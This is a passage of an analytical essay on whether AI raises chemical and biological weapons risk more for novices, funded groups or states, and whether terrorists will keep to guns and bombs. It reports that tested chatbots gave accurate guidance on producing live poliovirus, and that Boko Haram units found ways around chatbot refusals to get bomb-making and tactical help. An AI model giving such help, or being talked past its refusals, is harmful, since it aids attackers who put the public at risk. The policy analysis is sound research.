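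The OPCW group's most important finding is that people with limited technical backgrounds may gain access to sophisticated chemical capabilities. Making highly toxic chemicals has historically required a lot of tacit knowledge, which chemists build up by solving problems and moving from small quantities to larger ones. Planning software can now help with some of the decisions that used to depend on that experience, and automated equipment can take over some of the manual work, so the group expects less dependence on human expertise.

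That last point has weaker support than the rest. The group relied on published research and expert presentations, and the article it cites on wider access for people with limited training is about AI and synthetic biology. Its proposals for the makers of chemical software, such as checking who users are and testing models for dangerous abilities before release, also draw on work about biological tools. The analogies are sensible, but Hersman and Nelson's objection applies to them too, because evidence about one kind of weapon may not carry over to another.

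The group's third concern is that the warning signs of a weapons programme could change. Investigators have traditionally watched for purchases of particular chemicals and equipment. Those purchases would reveal only part of the activity if someone designed a substance on a computer and had a remote laboratory make it. Other signs might appear in the records of software companies and laboratories, such as requests about highly toxic chemicals with no legitimate purpose, or a series of increasingly worrying queries. These records could make some activities easier to trace, if companies keep and review them.

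This strengthens Hersman and Nelson's case for sharing information. If the earliest evidence of a chemical plot is in a company's records, an inspector who never sees those records will miss it. But this does not support their further suggestion that people who plan chemical attacks tend to move on to biological ones, because the OPCW's group didn't study motives.

### What the working group recommends

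The group made 16 recommendations. Several address misuse directly:

- keep track of automated laboratories, and run exercises based on realistic uses
- maintain a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, and make them aware of the risks
- work with AI developers, chemists and scientific publishers
- develop a list of signs of misuse, with help from experts in member states
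- use AI to identify chemicals of concern before they become a threat

Many of the others are about how the OPCW itself could use AI, for example to process countries' declarations, identify chemicals from instrument readings and train inspectors. The group also wants member states to learn to recognise misuse, and countries with advanced AI to help those with less.

None of this obliges AI companies to do anything. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it can only inform and persuade, or contribute to standards that others enforce. *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (Hotchkiss and Mousannif, 2026) explains that the working group gave scientific advice and that any political decisions are up to the organisation's director-general and member states.

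Money is another obstacle. In November 2026, the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid what it owed, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). The organisation might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria, so it is hard to see how it could also hire AI specialists and monitor a fast-moving industry.

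### Materials, equipment and handling

The main reply to these concerns is that a chemical weapon is a physical object. VCDNP's *Revolution or Evolution* (2026), a guide for diplomats, says that weapons of mass destruction have traditionally required materials, specialised facilities and human expertise. Of these, AI mostly provides expertise. It can explain a procedure, but the attacker still has to obtain controlled materials, find somewhere to work and avoid being poisoned. Each of these also gives the police or a supplier a chance to notice.

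The OPCW's group largely accepts this reply for the near term. Its report lists access to ingredients, specialised equipment and supply chains as barriers alongside tacit knowledge. Members discussing automated laboratories in September 2025 agreed that cost, safety and the difficulty of scaling up still required substantial human expertise with toxic chemicals. The OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025) records their view that this limits the immediate risk of misuse, though they wanted continued vigilance. This is consistent with the group's warning about people with little training in chemistry, because they could use software to identify a toxic molecule long before they could make it.

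The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious. It cites "some experts" who think equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures remain serious obstacles for novices, and it describes the overall effect of AI on chemical and biological risk as substantially uncertain. This is partly because the most informative experiments, which would test whether AI helps people make a chemical weapon, could break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often study harmless substitutes, such as making medicines. Governments also classify much of the relevant information, particularly about how states use AI. The lack of direct evidence therefore does not show that the risk is either high or low.

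The physical barriers are also much lower for some attackers than for others. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a novice has a 20% chance of producing a workable plan and a 5% chance of carrying it out, which gives a 1% chance of success. If AI raises the first figure to 80%, the chance of success rises only to 4%. An organisation with money, premises and trained chemists might have a 70% chance of producing the plan and an 80% chance of carrying it out, which gives a 56% chance of success. The same AI might raise the first figure only to 80%, because the chemists already know most of what it can tell them. Yet the organisation's chance of success would rise to 64%, a gain of 8 percentage points compared with the novice's 3.

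## The case that funded groups and states are the greater danger

The organisation in that example gains more because it can act on the advice. People who see funded groups and states as the greater danger think this is generally true. Such attackers already have premises, equipment, money for salaries and ways to get materials. They often lack people who can turn scientific training into a working weapon, and AI can supply knowledge far more easily than it can supply a laboratory.

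Past spending suggests that money rarely holds back well-funded groups and states. By the estimates Righetti uses, Aum Shinrikyo spent $60 million on weapons of mass destruction from a fortune of $500 million to $2 billion, so it could have spent several times as much. The United States spent about $700 million on biological weapons, and the Soviet Union spent fifty times that. Yet according to *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), weapons programmes rarely achieve the expected results, however large the investment.

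Lentzos and colleagues argue in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* (2024) that skill is a bigger obstacle than materials. Living organisms evolve and are sensitive to handling, so a team has to learn through long trial and error. Lentzos and colleagues doubted that AI would lead to more use of biological weapons within a few years. But if skill is what capable attackers lack, a tool that supplies it could be worth more to them than extra money. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) describes AI as already shortening work that once required years of specialised expertise and costly laboratories.

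### How close an attacker is to success

One of Righetti's reasons for starting with novices was that capable attackers have less room to improve. However, in an interview with Wiblin (2026), Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that the field has concentrated on the wrong attackers, and that AI helps people with some expertise more than it helps beginners. Wiblin suggested picturing the chance of success as an S-shaped curve that rises with expertise, where people at the bottom fail even with good advice, people at the top succeed without it, and people in the middle gain the most.

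An attacker's position on the curve depends on the task. In the invented figures below, AI triples everyone's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), and a harder weapon divides everyone's odds by thirty.

| | Established weapon, without AI → with AI | Harder weapon, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2% → 6% | 0.07% → 0.2% |
| Funded group | 40% → 67% | 2% → 6% |
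| State programme | 95% → 98% | 39% → 66% |

With the established weapon, the funded group gains 27 percentage points, while the novice and the state gain 3 or 4. With the harder weapon, the state gains 27 points and the novice almost nothing. Capable attackers therefore need AI less than others do only when they can already make the weapon. This reasoning also fits Wiblin's suggestion that novices might gain most in the simplest chemical attacks, which more capable people could manage without help.

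Assuming that AI triples everyone's odds may understate the advantage of trained people. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* points out that AI's usefulness depends on its users' existing skills and their "absorptive capacity", their ability to take in and apply new knowledge. A trained team can test a suggestion and discard it if it fails, while a novice may not notice that it is wrong.

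Novices vastly outnumber weapons programmes, but AI help to a few programmes could add as many expected deaths. In April 2025 the US government assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes and that Iran still intended to do such research. It also had concerns about China. If AI raised the yearly chance that each of these four countries causes an epidemic, by attack or accident, by 0.12 percentage points, and each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, that would add 12,000 expected deaths a year. Righetti's AI scenario adds as many through lone attackers. With averages instead of Righetti's medians, the increase would have to be about half a percentage point to match. Nobody knows whether the real effect is larger or smaller than that.

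### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo ran a chemical weapons programme and the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme discovered so far. The main study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises the study's findings and the cult's history.

The Aum cult grew out of a yoga studio founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partially blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. Aum had about 4,000 members by 1989 and about 10,000 in Japan by 1995, along with some two dozen properties and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia.

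Aum's aims changed as it grew. In 1985 Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could help to avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that they should bring it about. The cult also became more violent. After a follower drowned by accident in 1988, Asahara had the body burned in secret. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave, and later a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes, a humiliation that seems to have turned it towards mass murder.

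About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the killings and attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. The crimes the inner circle had already committed together made it hard for them to leave and easier to go further.

The cult's weapons work stopped and started. In 1990 members carried out biological attacks on targets including Japan's parliament and the Imperial Palace, but nobody fell ill. That autumn police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, although the police knew nothing about them. It resumed biological work in 1992, apparently on Asahara's whim, and more attacks in 1993 also failed. Meanwhile members looked into plasma guns and earthquake machines, and bought land in Australia where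 they hoped to find uranium. When neighbours complained of a smell from one of the cult's buildings, police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the Tokyo subway attack.

As far as anyone knows, Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks harmed no one. Its chemical programme, which became a substitute for the biological one, killed people on several occasions. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin, a nerve agent, in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Police later arrested Asahara and other leaders. By then, Asahara had decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

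### Expertise or organisation

Aum's history can support the view that expertise was the bottleneck. Both programmes had the same leader, wealth and need for secrecy, but the chemists made a weapon that killed people and the biologists did not. The head of the biological work had studied virology at doctoral level but had little practical experience with bacteria. When the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched the study, Danzig said that growing bacteria requires a hands-on feel, whereas with chemical weapons, "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). If expertise was the bottleneck, an AI tutor might have given the biologists much of what they lacked. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accordingly predicts that similar groups could do far more damage with AI.

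The same events can support the view that poor organisation and the need for secrecy held the group back. Asahara started projects on impulse, and his followers soon lost interest in them. The group lost its facilities because it feared a raid, and it avoided ordinary suppliers so as not to leave a trail. It also kept launching biological attacks without evidence that it had made anything harmful. Good advice, whether from a person or an AI, would have been of little use to a leader who ignored bad news.

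Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, supports the second view. She found that organisational problems held back small programmes, such as Aum's and South Africa's, as well as large ones. These problems were worst in covert programmes, because secrecy makes it hard to share knowledge.

Bleek thinks any of several obstacles might have stopped the cult from carrying out a successful biological attack. If so, removing only the lack of expertise would have changed little. Comparing the cult's chemical and biological programmes doesn't settle how much expertise mattered, because the biological task was harder as well as less well staffed. But the chemical programme shows that a secretive and badly run organisation can make a chemical weapon if it has the right chemists. The argument that AI could supply the missing expertise is therefore stronger for chemical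 weapons than for biological ones.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme had nearly everything that Aum lacked, but its scientists still took years to learn the work. The programme lasted more than six decades, employed tens of thousands of people and had a government to protect it from the police. In *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, a facility that the Soviet government set up in the 1970s with leading virologists from Novosibirsk. Experienced weapons scientists trained the virologists, who still needed about five years to learn the skills specific to weapons. American scientists, who had no such teachers, told her they had needed about two decades.

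Aum had roughly five years, with interruptions, and no experienced teachers. It also switched from one biological weapon to another. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that switching makes success harder, because expertise with one organism is little help with the next. In her view, only the United States and the Soviet Union ever succeeded in developing biological weapons, and even their success was limited.

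AI could shorten parts of this kind of apprenticeship. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Somatic knowledge is physical skill, such as skill with laboratory tools. Weak tacit knowledge consists of unwritten tricks that people can put into words. Communal knowledge comes from combining many specialities. Sandbrink expects AI assistants to help with the last two but to do little for physical skill.

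There is strong reason to worry about capable attackers. A novice lacks all three kinds of knowledge, and AI would help with only two of them, not with hands-on skill. A state laboratory already employs people with that skill, so AI would help with what the laboratory lacks. Teams would still have to test their work in the real world, which takes time, but a government can provide the sites and secrecy for that more easily than a terrorist group can.

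### Fewer people and less time

A programme that needs fewer specialists has fewer people who might give it away. If each person has a probability p of exposing the programme in a given year, independently of the others, then:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − p)^(people × years)

If each member independently has a 1% chance per year of exposing the plot, a team of 100 working for five years has a 99% chance of being discovered. If AI let ten people do the work in two years, the chance would fall to 18%. The group would also need to approach fewer potential recruits, any of whom might call the police.

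The 1% leak rate is invented, and for a closed state it must be far too high. At that rate, a programme with 10,000 employees would have about a hundred leaks a year, yet US intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet programme even near the end of the Cold War. Aum also escaped detection for years despite repeated contact with the police. Smaller teams might therefore help less by preventing discovery than by reducing the inefficiency that secrecy causes. Covert programmes restrict what each group of staff may know, so people who could solve a problem together never discuss it.

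Sandbrink writes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, and probably terrorist groups too. AI that can carry out scientific work with little supervision might let a few people do what once took a large team. A chatbot that only answers questions would not, since people would still have to do the work. If Aum's biologists failed because of organisational problems, AI agents and automated laboratories are more worrying than chatbots that give better advice.

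A small programme is also easier to hide than a large military one, which leaves evidence such as special munitions, dedicated units and training exercises. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, write that intelligence services are largely unable to detect covert biological programmes, particularly small ones, because the work looks almost the same as civilian science. An annotated bibliography from CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, places this article beside the work of Kadlec, who wants governments to treat secretive state-linked biological research as a security problem.

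### What would make states want these weapons

AI could also make the most capable attackers more dangerous. States have mostly found biological weapons too unreliable to use in war. According to Sandbrink, the United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq never used its biological weapons either, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. If AI made such weapons more predictable, or let an attacker confine the harm to a particular place or population, states might want them more.

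CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024) makes a similar argument. Weapons with more precise effects would dramatically change states' incentives, for example by letting them sabotage another country's food supply with less risk to their own people. But CNAS called these abilities speculative and thought large biological attacks by states unlikely in the near term. Its most pressing AI-related concern was that AI could help non-state attackers. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the forecast may be out of date, but the report supports a warning about future state programmes better than a claim that states are already the main danger.

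Whether a weapon could target people by ancestry is particularly uncertain. Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* (2026) judges targeted weapons feasible but technically difficult. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recalls that when Russian propaganda described a weapon that would harm only Russians, Russian scientists objected that no gene makes a person Russian. Pathogens could also be made more dangerous without targeting ancestry. Moulange argues that engineers regularly outdo nature and could make pathogens worse than any natural one, and that AI could help even state programmes do so. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has also warned that people who already have expertise may become able to cause destruction on a larger scale.

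Cross and Carus think arguments like these give technology too much weight. About two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900, with a peak of ten at once in the late 1970s. Most had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Biology has advanced enormously since then, but the number of known programmes has fallen. Cross and Carus conclude that new capabilities have not created new intentions. Some past programmes began because influential scientists persuaded governments to fund them, and officials looked for a military use only afterwards.

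This is good evidence against expecting a rush of new programmes, but it has two weaknesses. If small covert programmes are nearly undetectable, a low count of known programmes is weak evidence of how many small ones exist. And Cross and Carus argue that states lack interest mainly because the weapons aren't very useful, which implies that states would become more interested if AI made them more useful. They therefore disagree with Sandbrink more about whether AI will remove the weapons' practical faults than about how governments decide.

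The most likely state uses may also be small. Most programmes since the Second World War have belonged to intelligence and security services and focused on assassination. Cross and Carus expect future uses to include sabotage and attacks on the economy as well. Small programmes can still kill many people. Rhodesia killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s with chemical and biological agents, according to a source Righetti cites, far more than biological terrorists killed worldwide in the half-century to 2019. AI could help a government do something similar without providing a breakthrough, by making the work cheaper or reducing the number of witnesses.

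### Threats and proxies

An attacker may gain from a weapon without using it. Righetti mentions a Chechen separatist leader who threatened to acquire biological weapons from a Soviet laboratory unless Russia released political prisoners. The Belfer Center also lists extortion among the ways criminals or terrorists might exploit AI-assisted biology. Counting expected deaths misses this harm, because a government may give in before anyone dies.

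AI could make such threats more common by giving more groups something to threaten with. It could also make bluffs more convincing, because a government that once dismissed threats from groups without trained scientists might have to take them seriously if it believed AI could replace the scientists. But to prove that a threat is real, a group has to reveal something about itself, which helps the police find it.

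States have less to gain from openly threatening to use biological weapons than terrorist groups, which have no international standing to lose. Cross and Carus argue that these weapons make poor strategic deterrents because a government would have to announce that it had them, which would do it great political damage now that almost every country has joined the treaty banning them.

A state that wants to avoid blame might instead give a weapon, or the ability to make one, to a proxy group that acts on its behalf. The proxy would gain the state's expertise, and the state could deny involvement. But the state would lose control of the weapon. The proxy might use it at the wrong time, sell it or turn against its sponsor, and investigators might trace it to the state. These risks are greatest with a contagious weapon and smaller with a limited supply of a chemical one.

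Know-how is also harder to hand over than a finished weapon. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a central policy was to pay its weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so they would not work for Iran or North Korea. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley originally agreed with this policy, but later found that at some institutes whole teams held the important knowledge, and that keeping those teams together preserved the most dangerous expertise. A sponsor would therefore have to send a proxy a team, or spend years training one. AI could make this easier if it could replace some of the missing specialists, but that is speculative. For now, a proxy would probably find a finished weapon much more useful than training in how to make one.

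### Deterrence and the danger to the user

Governments have territory, armies and leaders that other countries can punish, so fear of retaliation restrains them more than it restrains a lone attacker. Iraq's decision not to use its biological weapons is a plausible example. But other countries can punish an attacker only if they know who was responsible, and Cross and Carus think biological weapons appeal to states mainly because an attack is hard to trace. Deterrence should therefore work better against open warfare than against sabotage and assassination.

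Deterrence also does little to prevent accidents, such as the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, or attacks by a government on people under its own control, as in Assad's Syria. It would not have worked on Aum once Asahara wanted an apocalypse. Cross and Carus think that only apocalyptic groups are likely to seek a pandemic, and report that exhaustive searches have found no such groups today. That is reassuring, although Aum was peaceful in its first years.

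Contagious weapons also endanger whoever releases them. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* notes that nobody can aim a virus, and that an attacker would have trouble hiding an effort to vaccinate its own people first. For almost any practical purpose, bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to control. COVID-19 probably made the risk to attackers clearer by showing how far a virus can spread.

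This is the best argument against expecting states to start epidemics on purpose. It doesn't cover accidents, and it hardly applies to non-contagious weapons.

### States that build their own models

A government that can train its own AI does not need a chatbot from an American company, and no company can impose safeguards on it. AI companies can therefore do less about state programmes, but the programmes are no less dangerous. If anything, estimates based on safeguarded public models will understate the help available to the most advanced states.

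But few countries can train a leading model. The others could use open-weight models, which they can run without leaving records with the developer. Zhang cites an estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. If the same lag applies to knowledge about weapons, open-weight models should reach that level by February 2027 at the latest.

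## The case that unconventional weapons get too much attention

The arguments so far differ on which attackers and weapons matter most, but all are based on the premise that AI could make a chemical or biological attack substantially more likely. Some terrorism specialists doubt this and expect AI to change little for weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, because terrorists prefer simple methods and such weapons require more than information. Other analysts think AI is already making terrorists more dangerous, but with guns and explosives. The two views are compatible, though the evidence for each is different.

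### Why terrorists prefer simple weapons

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. They describe most terrorist groups as technologically conservative, for good reason. Simple weapons are cheap and dependable, and they cause enough fear. A group that experiments may waste scarce money, embarrass itself by failing and attract police attention. Even the September 11 attacks combined two old methods, hijacking and suicide attack.

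Terrorists adopt new technology quickly when it helps them communicate, as Islamic State did with social media, but they have been much slower to adopt new ways of killing. Al-Qaeda put considerable resources into chemical and biological research in the 1990s and early 2000s, but never showed that it could use the results in a serious attack. In 2009 President Obama warned that al-Qaeda and other groups wanted to launch cyberattacks on the United States, yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Sceptics see the warnings about AI as similarly overstated. They also point out that money spent preparing for a hypothetical catastrophe can't be spent on stopping attacks with knives, vehicles and guns.

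Many groups also have political reasons to limit the killing. A group that relies on local people for recruits, money and legitimacy risks losing all three if it kills indiscriminately, as *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out.

Fear of failure could keep a group loyal to bombs even if AI made something else deadlier on average. Suppose a group expects a bombing to succeed half the time and kill 20 people, and a chemical attack to succeed one time in fifty and kill 300. The expected deaths are 10 and 6. If AI raised the chances of success to 60% and 10%, they would be 12 and 30. A group that wanted only to kill as many people as possible would switch to chemicals. A group that couldn't afford a failure probably wouldn't, because nine out of ten chemical attacks would still fail. (All these numbers are invented.)

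This argument is good for typical terrorists but much weaker for the few who might attempt mass murder with an unusual weapon. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves see a bigger danger in cults and nihilistic individuals, who have no supporters to lose. Aum Shinrikyo kept trying biological weapons after repeated failures. The FBI now has a category for "nihilistic violent extremists", people who hate society at large and want to bring about its collapse. The argument also doesn't cover states.

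### Obstacles that information does not remove

Even a terrorist who wants a biological weapon has to make one. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence that AI would help. The paper first appeared in December 2024, and its 13 authors include staff of the AI companies Cohere and Mistral. It describes an attack as a chain of steps, from an intention and an idea, through making and testing an organism, to releasing it. A chatbot mainly helps with the early steps, before the physical work begins.

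Peppin and colleagues knew of no study that connected better access to information with success at the later stages, and the early uplift experiments that compared chatbots with the internet alone had found no statistically significant benefit. They were also unimpressed by specialised AI tools trained on biological data, which still made mistakes on familiar tasks, lacked good data, and needed expert users. They concluded that AI posed no immediate biological risk, but warned that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the risk from future systems.

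Peppin and colleagues thought that specialised tools were a danger mostly in the hands of states and other sophisticated users, because using them takes expertise. They found this reassuring because it left fewer people to watch. But if they are right, that is also a reason to study these attackers, whom the lone-wolf epidemic model leaves out.

The review also mentions estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials to make a dangerous virus. Righetti's central figures also imply 30,000 capable people with laboratory biology PhDs, but they include roughly 400,000 more people without one, half of them science and engineering graduates. The estimates agree on the number of specialists and differ only on how many other people could learn to do the work.

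The evidence in the review comes mostly from models released in 2023 and 2024, so it is of little use for judging those of late 2026. Even in January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) reported growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons, for both novices and experts. The point about the chain holds up better because it depends less on which models the researchers tested.

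### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is the obstacle that people disagree about most. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper by Brent and McKelvey (2025) for the American research organisation RAND, argues that safety assessments which rely on this obstacle create "a false sense of security".

Brent and McKelvey begin by arguing that a skill is no longer tacit once somebody puts it into words. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, they break the supposed skill of an experienced scientist down into separate abilities and argue that an AI model could explain each of them. A beginner could then learn from a model what used to require a teacher.

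Brent and McKelvey's main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who murdered 77 people in July 2011. Breivik had no real scientific training, but he learned from the internet how to make a large bomb. Written instructions weren't enough by themselves, so he had to choose between alternatives, adapt to what he could get, and work out why things had gone wrong. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

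Brent and McKelvey then questioned three AI models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By their account, all three gave accurate guidance on producing live poliovirus, which they chose as a test case for other viruses. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. In an earlier, June 2025 version of the paper, they also criticised existing tests for overlooking how AI helps people who are already skilled, and said it might be too late for better tests to make a difference.

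Critics can challenge each part of this argument. The dialogues tested whether the models' guidance was accurate, not whether a beginner could follow it. A beginner can hear exactly how to play the violin and still be unable to play it. Sandbrink expects AI to help little with this physical kind of tacit knowledge. Brent and McKelvey could reply that a determined beginner would practise, with the model explaining each failure, much as Breivik taught himself with the internet. The two sides would then disagree about how much practice people need and how many would keep going. Righetti's figures on persistence suggest that many would give up.

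Breivik's success is evidence that written information can sometimes replace training, but it doesn't show how often. Nobody knows how many people tried something similar and failed, since those who give up quietly leave little trace. He also succeeded without AI, so his case can't show how much a chatbot would add to what is already on the internet.

The step from explosives to viruses is the most doubtful part of the argument. If Danzig is right that growing bacteria is less like following a recipe than chemistry is, Breivik's case is better evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones. The Soviet virologists' five-year apprenticeship also suggests that biological expertise is hard to acquire. But they were learning to build weapons, which is harder than producing a known virus in a laboratory, so the need for tacit knowledge could be a strong barrier to building a weapon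 but only a weak one to producing the virus.

Byman and Subrahmanian, writing after the RAND paper, still list tacit knowledge among the major constraints on biological terrorism, along with laboratories, materials and organisation. Brent and McKelvey give good reason not to treat tacit knowledge as a fixed barrier, but they don't show that the barrier is low.

Breivik killed far more people with guns than with the bomb that took him so much effort. The bomb killed eight people, and the shooting killed 69.

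### The argument about ordinary weapons

Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, thinks AI companies are preparing for the wrong attacks. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published in Breaking Defense in September 2026, he writes that terrorists already kill thousands of people every year with guns and explosives. Many of their attacks fail because of technical incompetence or poor logistics, and AI can help attackers overcome both. In his view, the most likely harm from AI is therefore an increase in successful conventional attacks.

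Brobst illustrates this with two pairs of attacks. By his count, the Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168, while the San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the Islamic State attacks in Paris killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics, and worries that AI could turn smaller attacks into larger ones.

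The comparison probably exaggerates what AI could do. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, whereas Islamic State sent several teams to Paris, including men who had fought in Syria. A chatbot could help plan an attack like the one in Paris, but it couldn't supply the men. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training and needed large amounts of material as well as instructions. Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make low-level attackers only slightly more competent, and they think stress, inexperience and bad organisation will continue to ruin attacks.

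Even a slight improvement in conventional attacks could lead to many more deaths, because there are so many attacks. Suppose terrorists kill 8,000 people a year with conventional weapons. If AI raised that by 10%, 800 more people would die each year. To match the 12,000 additional expected deaths in Righetti's main AI scenario, conventional deaths would have to rise by 150%, which seems very unlikely. But Righetti's estimate is extremely uncertain. If lone-wolf epidemics actually added 1,000 deaths a year, towards the low end of Righetti's range, conventional deaths would have to rise by only 12.5% to match. Brobst's claim that conventional attacks are the more probable harm is therefore much easier to defend than a claim that they will cause more deaths on average.

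### What AI contributed in Las Vegas and Delhi

Brobst supports his case with several incidents. In one, on New Year's Day 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Fortune (2025) reported the next day that he shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven people and did almost no damage to the hotel. The local sheriff thought Livelsberger had probably planned something more damaging. An FBI agent called the incident "a tragic case of suicide" by a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder, according to OPB's *The soldier who died in Cybertruck explosion* (2025).

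Brobst writes that law enforcement described this as the first known case in which someone used ChatGPT to build an explosive device. The sheriff made a slightly narrower claim, quoted by MPR News (2025), that it was the first incident he knew of "on U.S. soil" in which ChatGPT had helped someone build a particular device. Fortune later reported that police found Livelsberger had asked about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. domain-b's *Tesla Cybertruck blast in Las Vegas* adds that ChatGPT's answers contained already public information and warnings against harmful or illegal activities.

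ChatGPT probably saved Livelsberger some time, but the case is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, because he was a trained soldier, the information was available elsewhere, and the explosion killed nobody else. It is better evidence that people planning violence will use a chatbot as readily as a search engine. Brobst also mentions a Canadian school shooter who allegedly consulted ChatGPT before an attack in February 2026, but does not say whether or how ChatGPT helped.

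Byman and Subrahmanian describe a case from India with a clearer link to a terrorist organisation. In May 2026, investigators reportedly alleged that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, a man linked to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making an explosive device. If so, AI was one of at least two sources, and the allegation doesn't show whether he would have managed without it.

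### Islamic State's guidance and Boko Haram's AI units

According to Brobst, Islamic State has circulated a "Guide to AI Tools and Risks" to its supporters and trains people in person. It uses AI mostly for propaganda, but he reports that members have also consulted AI about bombs and remote-controlled vehicles. He gives no example of an attack that resulted. Byman and Subrahmanian cite reports that the group's branch in Afghanistan has run AI courses for its propagandists since 2023.

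Much better evidence comes from Nigeria, where trainers linked to Islamic State have worked with Boko Haram. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions, one of which is aligned with Islamic State. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises the study, which Juelich published in July 2026. Until then, most analysts had thought jihadists were slow to adopt AI and used it mainly for propaganda.

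The former members described a far more organised effort. Foreign trainers brought laptops to the camps between 2023 and 2025 and taught selected commanders to use several American and Chinese chatbots. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Both factions then created AI units, which questioned the chatbots and passed advice to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally had no direct access. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, but trained users told Juelich they had found ways around the refusals.

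The units asked for help with explosives, broken or captured weapons, tactics, and reviews of attacks that had gone badly. One man said the group had once sent 200 fighters on a mission and lost 60. With AI's help, he said, it had learned that 20 fighters were sometimes enough. Others said their bombs had become more powerful. Another former fighter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), said, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

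Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. The evidence is former members' recollections, and they may have credited AI with lessons the group would have learned anyway. Still, several people in rival factions described similar training and similar units, which is hard to dismiss as the experiment of a few enthusiasts.

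The study shows that terrorist groups are less cautious about new technology than the sceptics thought, since Boko Haram's factions adopted AI quickly and built an organisation around it. But the factions used AI to get more out of guns and bombs, which supports the sceptics' argument that terrorists prefer familiar weapons. Rebecca Hersman, who wants AI companies to pay more attention to chemical attacks, told the Washington Examiner that her own research had also found terrorists using AI for "operational assistance" rather than futuristic weapons.

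### Why ordinary weapons also call for several threat models

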